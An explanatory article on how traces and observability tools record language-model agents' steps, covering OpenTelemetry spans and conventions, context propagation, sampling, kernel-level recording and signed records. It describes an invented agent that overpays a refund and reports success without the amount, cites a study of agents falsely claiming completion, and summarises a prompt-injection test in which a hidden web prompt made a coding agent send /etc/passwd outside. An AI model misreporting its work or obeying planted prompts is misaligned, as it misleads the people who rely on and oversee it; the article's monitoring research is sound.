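# Trace viewers and observability tools for language-model agents

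## What an agent trace is and who reads it

An agent trace is a structured record of what a language-model agent did during one task. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action and ordinary code carries it out, for instance by searching a database, editing a file or paying out money. The trace lists these actions in order, with their timings and usually their input and output text. Developers read it in a trace viewer, an interface that lays out the steps. Trace viewers are the core of observability tools such as Langfuse, LangSmith, Arize Phoenix and MLflow. "Observability" is an older engineering term for working out what a running system is doing from the data it emits.

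Engineers built these tools to debug agents. But agents now also work for people who didn't help build them, and those people need to know what happened too.

### The agent loop

Agents run in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent's code assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, which contains a tool's name and arguments. If the output is a tool call, the code runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. An agent run, which Bolin calls a "turn", is one execution of the whole loop on one task, from the request to the final answer.

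Each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so a record of the run repeats the same text many times. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. He also points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine, and its closing message may be a single sentence about that code.

In this invented example, an agent's report differs from what it did. An employee of an online shop asks the shop's support agent to "Refund the damaged item in order 1042 and email the customer." The order contains a damaged item at $40 and an undamaged one at $25. In its first model call, the agent requests the tool `get_order`, which returns both items. In its second, it sends a question to `policy_checker`, a sub-agent (a separate agent with its own loop that handles part of the task). The sub-agent makes a model call, looks up the shop's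 rules with `search_policy`, and writes its reply in another model call. In its third model call, the main agent requests `issue_refund` with the amount 65, the total for both items, and the payment system pays $65. In its fourth, it requests `send_email`. In its fifth, it tells the employee, "I refunded the damaged item."

The refund should have been $40. The agent refunded the whole order, $25 too much, and no step raised an error.

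### Traces and spans

The trace of this run has 13 entries:

```
 1  agent run: refund request
 2  ├── model call 1              asks for get_order
 3  ├── tool: get_order           returns damaged item $40, sound item $25
 4  ├── model call 2              asks for policy_checker
 5  ├── sub-agent: policy_checker
 6  │   ├── model call            asks for search_policy
 7  │   ├── tool: search_policy   returns the refund rules
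 8  │   └── model call            writes the reply
 9  ├── model call 3              asks for issue_refund, amount 65
10  ├── tool: issue_refund        pays $65
11  ├── model call 4              asks for send_email
12  ├── tool: send_email          sends the email
13  └── model call 5              "I refunded the damaged item."
```

Each entry is a span, the record of one timed step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common standard for these records, and its documentation page *Traces* describes their parts. A span has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It also carries the identifier of the trace, which all 13 spans share, and the identifier of its parent span, the step that started it. The root span, number 1 here, has no parent. A viewer can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree even if the spans come from different machines.

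The model only requests tool calls, and the agent's code executes them. Span 10 is therefore under the agent run, next to the model call that requested the refund. OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for the company's own viewer, describes the same arrangement, with model responses and tool calls under the agent that performed them. Because of this arrangement, the branches don't show where the 65 came from, and a reader has to open span 9 to find out.

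An attribute is a named value attached to a span, such as the model's name or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A span's attributes depend on the instrumentation, which is the code that produces spans while the agent runs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide agreed names. According to the summary in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), these conventions represent each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span.

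One run normally makes one trace. Langfuse's *Tracing*, a teaching page by the maker of one of the viewers, recommends this as a rule of thumb and groups the traces of a longer conversation into a session. If the employee wrote back to ask how much the customer received, that question would start a second trace in the same session. Langfuse's reason is that it's hard to follow what happened when traces are too small, and hard to find individual failures when they are too large.

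A trace of thirteen spans is small. OpenAI's page describes a recorded 97-second turn in which a main agent and two sub-agents produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, for a total of 24 spans. The models wrote 2,699 of the 252,468 tokens the three agents used. The rest was input, which is expected when a loop keeps sending the model its own history.

### From web services to agents

The tree of spans comes from distributed tracing, a technique for following one request through a website that runs on many machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the tracing system that Google had by then used for over two years. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, and an engineer who saw a slow response often could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper gave each traced request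 an identifier, passed it from machine to machine, and recorded every remote call as a span with a parent. The research systems Pinpoint, X-Trace and an early version of Magpie had also used a global identifier to link events. Roughly 200 Google engineers used Dapper's interface on a typical weekday. Its designers found it more useful for performance problems than for discovering faults.

Some of Dapper's design choices suit agents badly. To protect privacy, it stored the name of each remote method but not the payload, the data that the call carried, unless a developer chose to add some. A span averaged 426 bytes. Recorded this way, span 10 would contain only the name `issue_refund` and two timestamps, without the 65. Dapper also kept only a sample of requests, at first about one in 1,024. That was enough for a busy service, where an important pattern that occurs once will occur thousands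 of times. But the employee wants to know about one refund, and a sample that small would almost certainly miss it.

An agent trace has to hold the text of prompts and replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls. In a conventional web service, fixed schemas and program logic largely define what one component sends to another. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers keep agents running, contrasts this with agents, whose inputs and outputs at each step often come from a model and can vary from run to run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction within the trace, between the hierarchy and metadata, which are structured, and the contents, which are largely free text. Software can easily sort spans by duration or add up their cost, but deciding whether a passage of refund policy justifies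 paying $65 requires a person or a model to read it.

The other large difference is that an agent can make a mistake without any span recording an error. OpenTelemetry gives every span one of three statuses: Unset, Error or Ok. Unset is the default and means that the operation completed without an error, while Ok means that a developer has explicitly marked the span as successful. All 13 spans of the refund run would correctly have the status Unset, because every operation completed. `issue_refund` paid the $65 that the agent requested, and the mistake was in the request.

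Operators treat a web service as healthy when it returns HTTP 200, the code for success, but *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) states that for agents "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence". The damage may also appear long after its cause, as when an outdated memory record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the tool itself is at fault and returns a well-formed response with a wrong number in it. In the refund run, however, every tool works correctly, so checking the tools' responses for faults would not help.

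Wang, Pei and colleagues give two closer parallels, both invented as illustrations. An expense agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. All its spans complete successfully, but it has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimbursed it. A medical scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one and then fails to find a free slot, though every tool call can return a success code.

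Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success when they have failed, using 9,876 recorded runs on tau2-bench. In this test, agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani counted a failed run as a "false success" if the agent's last message claimed completion. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, or about one in ten of all runs in each domain, since most runs succeeded. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, they made up only 3% of failures.

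These figures depend on Advani's method and on the models he tested. He identified the claims by matching phrases in the closing messages, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The models were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced. In his typical case, the agent announces an action that never took place. The refund run is slightly different because the agent did issue the refund, but for the wrong amount, and its closing sentence is not false but leaves out the amount.

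### The developer and the end user

A developer probably opens the refund trace because of a problem, such as an accounting report that does not add up. She wants to know which step failed and how to fix the agent. Working backwards from span 10, she finds the 65 in the output of span 9 and the two prices in span 3, and she checks span 8 in case the sub-agent recommended a full refund. To fix the agent, she might reword the instructions or change `issue_refund` so that it takes an item number instead of an arbitrary amount. She will want to know if other runs show the same fault, and she may replay this one to test her change.

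The employee who made the request is the end user. He delegated the task and now has to decide whether to accept the result. He has only one sentence to judge it by, which sounds fine, and no accounting report.

The trace does contain what he needs. The price of the damaged item is in span 3 and the amount paid is in span 10, and comparing 40 with 65 requires no knowledge of prompts or models. But it is hard to know that these are the two values to compare, because the tree displays them no more prominently than anything else. He also has less time to spend than the developer, because his work on a trace settles a single refund, while hers may improve every later run. If checking takes longer than issuing the refund by hand, he has gained nothing by delegating it.

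Most writing about traces assumes that developers will read them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents are built, says that observability makes an agent's steps visible to developers, operators and the agent itself, but does not include end users in this list. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), surveys treat traces as engineering artefacts for debugging and evaluation, and researchers in human-computer interaction have only begun to ask how people engage with them. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues say that traces are often too long and complex for non-technical users, and that they know of no earlier framework that uses traces to explain an agent's decisions to end users. They have some interest in claiming this gap because they are presenting such a framework, but the other two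 works describe much the same gap.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that one trace rarely serves developers, users and third parties without translation, because each group needs different information. Developers need detailed steps, exceptions and the state of the environment. Users need a clear account of the actions that had consequences and of what they can still change. A third party, such as a customer, may need only to see the action that concerned them and have a way to get it corrected.

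Their evidence is an audit of 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly included monitoring or traces, 6 included a checkpoint before a consequential action, and 2 included a way to undo or repair an action. One person did most of the coding, the sample was not representative, and the documents may disclose less than the systems do. Still, the imbalance is large, and it matters for the refund because the $65 has left the account by the time the employee can read the trace. Shi and DiFranzo would place the decisive check before the payment, showing the exact order and final price, because an issued refund may need compensation, whereas a simpler change could be reversed.

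They propose different views for different roles, all drawn from the same underlying record rather than a separate record for each audience, so that an explanation given to a user stays consistent with what happened. This would work only if the record already holds what the end user needs and the problem is how it is displayed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) provides some evidence that the display is at least part of the problem. In its three user studies, people missed errors when they checked an agent's work with an existing display of listed and summarised steps. But a better display cannot show information that was never recorded. Can one record serve both the developer who has to fix the agent and the end user who has to decide whether to accept its work?

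## How the steps of a run are recorded

The contents of a trace depend on where the recording takes place. Most trace viewers rely on instrumentation inside the agent that records each model call and tool call as the agent makes it. Other tools record from outside the agent, by relaying its network traffic or monitoring its effects on the operating system.

### Recording from inside the agent

Instrumentation often takes the form of a wrapper, a function that runs some code of its own before and after another function. A simplified wrapper for `issue_refund` might look like this:

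```
span = open_span("issue_refund", parent=current_span)
span.store("arguments", {"order": 1042, "amount": 65})
try:
    result = issue_refund(order=1042, amount=65)
    span.store("result", result)
    return result
except Exception:
    span.set_status("Error")
    raise
finally:
    span.close()
```

The wrapper opens a span, which records the start time, and records the span already open as its parent. It stores the arguments, runs the tool and stores the result. If the tool raises an exception, the wrapper sets the status to Error and passes the exception on. In either case it closes the span, which records the end time. The agent receives the same result as it would without the wrapper.

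The status here depends only on whether the tool raised an exception. If `issue_refund` returned the text "payment declined" as an ordinary result, the span's status would still be Unset.

Developers can add such wrappers by hand. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool for this. A developer marks where each task, phase, agent's step, message or call begins and ends in her program, and the tool creates, links and exports the spans. This takes few changes to the code, but a step she forgets to mark gets no span of its own. For prompts and tool arguments, llmmas-otel can store a short preview and a hash, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the text. Someone who has the original text can check it against the hash, but a reader who wants to know the refund amount needs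 the preview or the full arguments.

An agent framework, a library that supplies a ready-made agent loop, can also do the marking. Many frameworks run callbacks, which are functions that a developer registers to run at set moments, such as the start of a tool call. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that uses callbacks in PyCharm, a JetBrains programming environment. When the developer clicks Run, the plugin starts her program under a wrapper and attaches a callback handler to each component built with the LangChain framework. The handler streams every model call, tool call and change of step to the viewer, so the tree grows while the agent runs.

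A developer using the JetBrains plugin does not have to change her code, but she does have to use a supported framework. The first release supported only LangGraph, a framework from the LangChain family. JetBrains advertised the plugin in a pop-up in LangGraph projects. About 40% of the people who installed it from the pop-up captured a trace, compared with only about 12% of those who installed it after reading the release notes. Sokolov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to projects that used other frameworks.

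When a span closes, it usually goes into a queue in memory, and a background task exports the queued spans in batches so that the agent does not have to wait for the network after every step. OpenTelemetry's defaults for Go programs, set in *batch_span_processor.go*, are a queue of 2,048 spans, a five-second delay between exports and batches of up to 512 spans.

### Passing the trace identifier on

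Within one program, the instrumentation keeps the currently open span in memory, and each new span finds its parent there. A sub-agent on another server has no access to that memory, so the identifiers have to travel with the request. This is context propagation. As OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains, the sender injects the identifiers into the request and the receiver extracts them. For web requests, the default place is a header named `traceparent`, which looks like this:

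```
00-a0892f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-f03067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the calling span's identifier and a set of flags. The receiver gives its own spans the same trace identifier and makes the calling span their parent.

Suppose that `policy_checker` runs on its own server and that the main agent's request arrives there without this header. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, the specification for the libraries that create spans, covers this case in one rule: a new span uses its parent's trace identifier if there is a valid one, and otherwise the library generates a new identifier. The sub-agent's first span therefore starts a second trace, and the refund run comes apart:

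```
Trace A                             Trace B
 1  agent run: refund request        5  sub-agent: policy_checker
 2  ├── model call 1                 6  ├── model call
 3  ├── tool: get_order              7  ├── tool: search_policy
 4  ├── model call 2                 8  └── model call
 9  ├── model call 3
10  ├── tool: issue_refund
11  ├── model call 4
12  ├── tool: send_email
13  └── model call 5
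```

Neither trace contains an error, and each looks like a complete run. A developer who opens trace A can read the request to `policy_checker` in span 4, but she has to find trace B to learn whether the sub-agent recommended a full refund, and nothing in trace A points to trace B. If the sub-agent's server did not open span 5 either, its three remaining spans would have no common parent and would become three traces of one span each.

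The record of a run can also be split across traces when tools run as separate programs. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests between an agent, which acts as the client, and a server that offers tools or data. According to Langfuse's *MCP Tracing*, the client and server produce separate traces by default. To join them, the client puts its trace context in the `_meta` field of the tool call, and the server extracts it before opening any spans.

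This works only if both sides use the same names. A finished proposal in the Model Context Protocol documentation therefore fixes the key as plain `traceparent`, although keys in `_meta` normally begin with a domain name. Servers that look for the short name would miss a key written under the usual rule as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposes the same field for the Agent Client Protocol, which carries requests from client programs to agents.

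Software has adopted the MCP convention unevenly. The official Ruby library for MCP passes the keys to the server unchanged, but developers have to connect them to a tracing library themselves (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*). Strands Agents, an agent framework, adds the trace context to outgoing tool calls through a public option. On the server side, it has to patch private parts of version 1 of the `mcp` package, but version 2 passes the context on automatically. A run's trace can therefore split because one side has not upgraded a package.

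Operators sometimes split a trace deliberately. A service that uses Datadog's tracing library can continue an incoming trace, ignore it, or start a new trace linked to the old one. OpenTelemetry warns that outsiders can send forged headers to manipulate a service's traces, and that outgoing identifiers may reveal something about a company's internal systems. The shop would probably not want to accept trace identifiers from outsiders, even though each refusal leaves the same work recorded in two separate traces.

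### Spans that never reach the viewer

A span can also disappear after the instrumentation has created it. In the Go library, a full queue drops spans unless the developer has set it to make the program wait. Losing spans in a crash is a more serious problem for agents that act on the world. The queue holds only finished spans. In OpenTelemetry's Erlang version, *otel_batch_processor*, these stay in a table in memory until the next export. A crash erases the table and any spans that were still open.

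If the refund agent crashes one second after `issue_refund` returns, the payment system has already paid the $65, but span 10 may still be waiting in the queue. Span 1, the root, closes last, so it has not entered the queue yet. The viewer might receive a few early spans whose parent never arrives, or nothing at all. A developer can reduce the risk by following every payment with a call to ForceFlush, the function OpenTelemetry requires for exporting all waiting spans immediately. A crash between the payment and the flush would still lose the span. To cover that case, the agent would have to store a record of the intended payment before making it.

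Operators also use a rule called a sampler to drop some spans on purpose, which saves storage and processing. The specification's default sampler keeps every new trace. It keeps a span that has a parent only if the parent was sampled, which is indicated in the flags of `traceparent`. If the refund agent's trace is not sampled, `policy_checker` drops its spans too.

An operator can use a probability sampler to keep only a share of traces. The version that OpenTelemetry is now developing takes a 56-bit number R, typically from the random part of the trace identifier, and keeps the trace if R is at least a threshold T. To keep a quarter of all traces, the operator sets T at three quarters of the range. All spans of a run share one trace identifier, so the same threshold keeps or drops them together.

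This sampler runs before the step starts, when only the span's name, identifiers and first attributes exist, so it cannot selectively keep the runs that go wrong. A separate program called a Collector, which receives the spans, can also sample them later. A rule there could keep every trace with an error or an unusual duration, but it would still discard the refund run, which has neither.

### Gateways and kernel probes

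Recording from outside avoids some of these gaps because it does not depend on the agent's own code. A gateway or proxy, which is a server that relays the agent's calls to models and tools, can store each request and response. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, describes a design by Mishra and colleagues in which several agents share a gateway to outside services, and the gateway links each call to the agent that delegated it. Another system, Agent-Sentry, intercepts tool calls before they carry out a security-sensitive action.

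A gateway captures only the traffic that passes through it. A coding agent, for instance, works largely by running commands on the machine where it is installed, and one command may start dozens of other programs. Instrumentation inside the agent would typically record the command and all those programs as a single tool call.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records at the level of the operating system instead. It collects two streams of events using eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The first stream contains the prompts and replies exchanged with the model. AgentSight captures these through probes attached to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the functions that programs use to receive and send encrypted traffic. The probes can read the text because the prompts have not yet been encrypted and the replies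 have already been decrypted. The second stream contains kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a network address. A filter in the kernel discards events that do not come from the agent or from a program that the agent started, directly or indirectly.

AgentSight then has to match the two streams, since a kernel event carries no trace identifier. It traces processes through their parent processes back to the agent, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and searches for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the reply and the event. A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the matched record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

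In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the file `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts, to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model rated the run as a likely attack because the actions did not fit the stated goal. In another test, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third case, a team of six coding agents delayed one another by locking the same files.

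These are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm. They also write that their three signals "definitively establish causal relationships". That claim is too strong, because an unrelated program can start within half a second of a model's reply, and two agents can run the same command.

They measured the cost on three tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without:

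| Task | Without (s) | With (s) | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 | 132.33 | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 | 23.64 | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 | 92.72 | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, which the paper reports as less than 3%, but two of the three tasks exceed 3%. An agent's running time varies from run to run, so three runs give only a rough estimate of differences this small.

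### Matching agent steps to system events

Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, focus on how to match an agent's own reports with the operating system's observations. They argue that a wrong match can do more harm than a missing one, because it may attribute one agent's actions to another. Their tool keeps the two as separate evidence and joins them only under a strict rule.

When the agent's record contains a command, ExecWeave searches for processes that started soon afterwards. The search lasts at most three seconds by default, and ends earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process counts as a candidate if its program name or its arguments fit the command. Let s be the command and K(s) the set of candidates. The rule is then:

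```
match(s) = r      if K(s) contains exactly one process, r
match(s) = none   otherwise
```

ExecWeave draws no link when there are two plausible candidates, even if one fits better. It labels each link it draws as inferred and non-causal, and keeps the events that support it. It also grades the evidence behind each finding, from A for an action that the operating system attributed directly to a process down to D for an inference, with U for anything unclassified. A finding takes the grade of its weakest supporting link.

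Wong and Chen tested a weakness in this rule by removing the true process from the record and leaving one similar process in place. ExecWeave then found exactly one candidate and drew the wrong link. On their small set of artificial cases, a simpler rule that compared only the program's path did as well as the full method.

ExecWeave's portable collector takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals, so it misses any process that starts and ends between two snapshots. It recorded a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs with a 20-millisecond interval, and in none of 30 with a 500-millisecond interval. At the longer interval, it recorded processes that lasted about a quarter of a second in only 13 of 30 runs.

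The collector also added a median of 62.3% to the running time of the longest test workload, 85.2% to the middle one and 408.8% to the shortest, which went from taking about 0.09 seconds to 0.47. These workloads ran file operations and short processes without waiting for a model, so the figures are not directly comparable with AgentSight's. Wong and Chen say that their results do not support calling the tool low-overhead.

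Wong and Chen also ran the whole system once on a real group of agents, built with the AutoGen framework and a small model running on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and replies and linked three agents to the process in which they ran. This shows that the parts can work together, but one run on one framework is too little to show how often the links are right. Wong and Chen also did not test whether the graph helps people debug agents.

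### What each record leaves out

Suppose that `issue_refund` returns "ok" and the wrapper stores this in span 10. The span shows only that the tool returned "ok", although a reader will naturally take it to mean that the customer has the money. The tool might return "ok" as soon as the payment provider accepts the request, before any money moves, or a fault in its code might make it return "ok" every time. Wong and Chen similarly point out that the agent's record of a command does not prove that the program ran.

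An outside recorder would also log the agent's machine connecting to the payment provider at that moment. This makes it more likely that the tool attempted the payment, but a local recorder cannot capture what happens on the provider's machines. The same limit applies to any remote MCP server. The provider's own records would be better evidence. If the agent's code queried the provider for the order's refund status after each payment and stored the response, the trace would contain evidence from a source other than the tool.

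A complete record of what an agent did may not show why it did it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compared 16 logging approaches among them. Most of the approaches record the inputs, outputs and timings of individual calls. Fewer record the agent's reasoning (the plans or rationales it writes out) or its permissions (what it was allowed to do). Inputs and outputs are available wherever a call takes place, but the agent has to write out its reasoning, and someone has to attach the permissions to each action.

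Recording permissions would be useful in the refund run. If span 10 contained the limit "refund the damaged item only" alongside the amount of 65, a simple program could check that amount against the prices in span 3. Recorded reasoning might explain how the agent arrived at 65, although a model's written reasons may not be what actually caused its choice.

Messages between agents are also harder to record. Wang and colleagues found that logging approaches capture them less consistently than local calls, because a useful record must identify both agents and their relationship as well as the activity at each end. Some approaches keep this information. For example, llmmas-otel creates one span for sending a message and another for receiving it. Without this information, the developer could read everything that the main agent and `policy_checker` each did and still not know which answer belonged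 to which request.

Inside and outside recording each supply what the other lacks, but the survey found that only a few approaches combine them. Most record from inside, and a smaller group records from outside. The survey concentrated on published research and excluded product documentation that lacked enough technical detail, so commercial tools may differ. But Wong and Chen checked the documentation of five commercial tools, including LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix, in September 2026 and found no description of independent operating-system recording as a built-in feature. Developers can still add such observations as custom spans.

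### Signed and append-only records

A trace is ordinary data, and whoever controls the storage can normally change it. This matters little to a developer debugging her own agent, but more to an employee who disputes what the agent did, because the company that runs the agent may also hold the only record.

ExecWeave can store a list of hashes with a run's files, so if someone later edits a file, its hash no longer matches the list. But Wong and Chen warn that this will not stop a determined attacker if the list and the files are kept in the same place, because anyone who can rewrite both can make them match again.

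A digital signature makes it harder to change a record undetected. The signer computes it from the record with a secret key, and others can verify it without that key. An append-only store accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones. Often each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so removing one from the middle breaks the chain. Someone outside the company should keep a copy of the latest hash, because the company could otherwise rebuild the whole chain or cut off its end.

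These measures let a reader verify that an entry has not changed since it was signed and that the signer had the key, but the entry can still be false. If a faulty `issue_refund` returned "ok" without issuing the refund, the signed span would pass every check, and a user might trust the false entry more because it was signed. The record can also be incomplete, because a span that a crash destroyed or a sampler dropped cannot be signed. If the agent's own process holds the key, an attacker who takes over the agent can sign anything.

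It therefore matters who signs the record. Kernel probes have an advantage over a wrapper because the agent cannot avoid them by skipping the recording code, although an administrator of the machine can still switch them off. For the refund, the most useful signature would be the payment provider's, on a receipt with the order number and the $65 amount.

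## The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

A viewer can display a span properly only if it knows what each attribute means. Suppose that three tools record the refund agent's model calls, and each one stores the model's name under a different key:

```
gen_ai.request.model     OpenTelemetry's conventions
llm.model_name           OpenInference
openclaw.model           OpenClaw
```

OpenInference is a set of attribute names from Arize, the company that makes the Phoenix viewer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has some attributes of its own. A viewer that adds up costs by `gen_ai.request.model` would leave out any span that records the model only under an OpenInference or OpenClaw key. It would not report an error, because it can't distinguish a renamed attribute from a missing one.

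Semantic conventions prevent this if the instrumentation and the viewer both follow them. They define each attribute's name, value type and meaning, and when the instrumentation should record it. For instance, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` is an integer that counts the tokens in the prompt, including any the provider had cached from an earlier request. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the official registry, lists 50 current attributes and five deprecated ones. The conventions don't create spans, so someone still has to write instrumentation that follows them.

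### Operations and span names

The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` records what kind of step a span covers. These values matter most for agents:

| Operation | What the span covers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One model call | Spans 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 13 |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Spans 3, 7, 10 and 12 |
| `invoke_agent` | One agent working on a task | Spans 1 and 5 |
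| `create_agent` | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | None |
| `invoke_workflow` | A workflow with steps fixed in advance | None |
| `retrieval` | A search for documents or other information | Possibly span 7 |
| `plan` | An agent's planning step | None |

The registry also has `generate_content` for model calls that mix text with other media, `text_completion` for an older kind of model call, and `embeddings` for turning text into lists of numbers that software can compare. The instrumentation must use a listed value if one applies; otherwise it may use its own.

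More than one value can seem to apply to the same span. `search_policy` is a tool that searches the shop's rules, so one instrumentation might record span 7 as `execute_tool` and another as `retrieval`. A viewer that counts tool calls would find four in the first trace and three in the second.

`plan` is the newest operation in the table, and the registry doesn't list it. The GitHub contributor Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) proposed it in April in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, arguing that planning should have its own span because it has its own duration, error status and place in the tree. By August, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, included `plan` among the current operations. Wang adds that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning and appear only if the framework or its instrumentation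 emits them.

Span names start with the operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends following it with the requested model for a model call, and with the data source for a retrieval. For agents and tools, the second part is the name of the agent or tool. Applied to the refund run, the rule gives this tree:

```
 1  invoke_agent refund_agent              INTERNAL
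 2  ├── chat example-model                 CLIENT
 3  ├── execute_tool get_order             INTERNAL
 4  ├── chat example-model                 CLIENT
 5  ├── invoke_agent policy_checker        INTERNAL
 6  │   ├── chat example-model             CLIENT
 7  │   ├── execute_tool search_policy     INTERNAL
 8  │   └── chat example-model             CLIENT
 9  ├── chat example-model                 CLIENT
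10  ├── execute_tool issue_refund          INTERNAL
11  ├── chat example-model                 CLIENT
12  ├── execute_tool send_email            INTERNAL
13  └── chat example-model                 CLIENT
```

The last column is the span kind, a standard OpenTelemetry field. `CLIENT` marks a call to something outside the program, such as a model on a provider's server, and `INTERNAL` marks work inside it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* allows either kind for `invoke_agent`. In the tree above, `policy_checker` runs in the same program as the main agent. If it ran on its own server, the main agent would record the call as `CLIENT`. This helps a developer read a broken trace, because a `CLIENT` agent span with nothing below it may mean that the remote agent's spans ended up in a separate trace.

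### The main attributes

The conventions give each attribute a requirement level. For a model call, the main ones are:

| Attribute | Value | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The operation, such as `chat` | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The provider, such as `anthropic` | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the agent asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session or conversation | Required if available |
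| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that replied | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens read and written | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Why the model stopped writing | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The prompt and the reply | Opt-in |

Only two of these are required in every case, so a span can follow the conventions and still contain very little.

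The conventions define separate attributes for the requested model and the model that replied because the two can differ. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide by the database company Greptime, gives the example of a request for `gpt-4o-mini` that returns a reply from `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`, a dated version. If an agent began to behave differently on a certain day, a developer can check the name of the model that replied, because the provider may have changed the version while her code still requested the same model.

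The provider's name is less reliable. Many companies let customers reach their models through OpenAI's client library, and instrumentation for that library may record `openai` even when another company's model replies. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and suggests that the model names and the server's address may help to identify the actual provider.

Under the conventions, instrumentation should also set the operation, provider, requested model and server address when it creates the span, so that a sampler can use them, for example to keep all calls to one model.

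### The refund span

Under the conventions, span 10 might look like this:

```
name      execute_tool issue_refund
kind      INTERNAL
status    Unset

gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name              issue_refund
gen_ai.tool.type              function
gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_7f3a

# only if the operator has turned on the recording of contents
gen_ai.tool.call.arguments    {"order": 1042, "amount": 65}
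gen_ai.tool.call.result       {"status": "ok"}
```

The conventions leave contents out by default, so the span shows only that the agent called `issue_refund` and that the call raised no error. A viewer could add the duration, but the span doesn't include the refund amount.

With content capture turned on, a reader can see the refund amount of 65 in span 10, but nothing in that span shows that it is too high. The damaged item's price is in the result of span 3, and the instruction to refund only that item is in the input messages of span 2. Because the agent loop sends the model its whole history each time, the input messages of span 13, the last model call, contain the request, both prices and the refund amount. A developer who has time to open only one span should probably open that one.

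The comparison would be harder to automate. The conventions name the attribute that holds the arguments, but the shop names the arguments themselves. Another shop might write `value` instead of `amount`, or record the sum as 6500 cents. A general-purpose viewer can therefore display the 65, but it has no information that the number is a sum of money or that it should match a price in span 3. The shop's developers would have to write that check themselves.

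### Changes from 2024 to 2026

OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024. At first, the group dealt only with calls to models. An early edition of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* was marked "Experimental" and required every span to have the kind `CLIENT`, which would not suit an agent or a tool inside the program.

According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how instrumentation records a conversation. Earlier instrumentation emitted a separate event, a timestamped record, for each message. The refund agent's five model calls have prompts of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 messages, because each call repeats the history and adds a tool call and its result. With the five replies, that makes 30 events, not counting the sub-agent's. Developers found such events difficult to search and to match with each other.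 Since version 1.37, each model call has one list of input messages and one of output messages, with any separate system instructions in a third attribute. The instrumentation stores these either on the span or in a single event. This reduces the number of records, but the lists still repeat the history.

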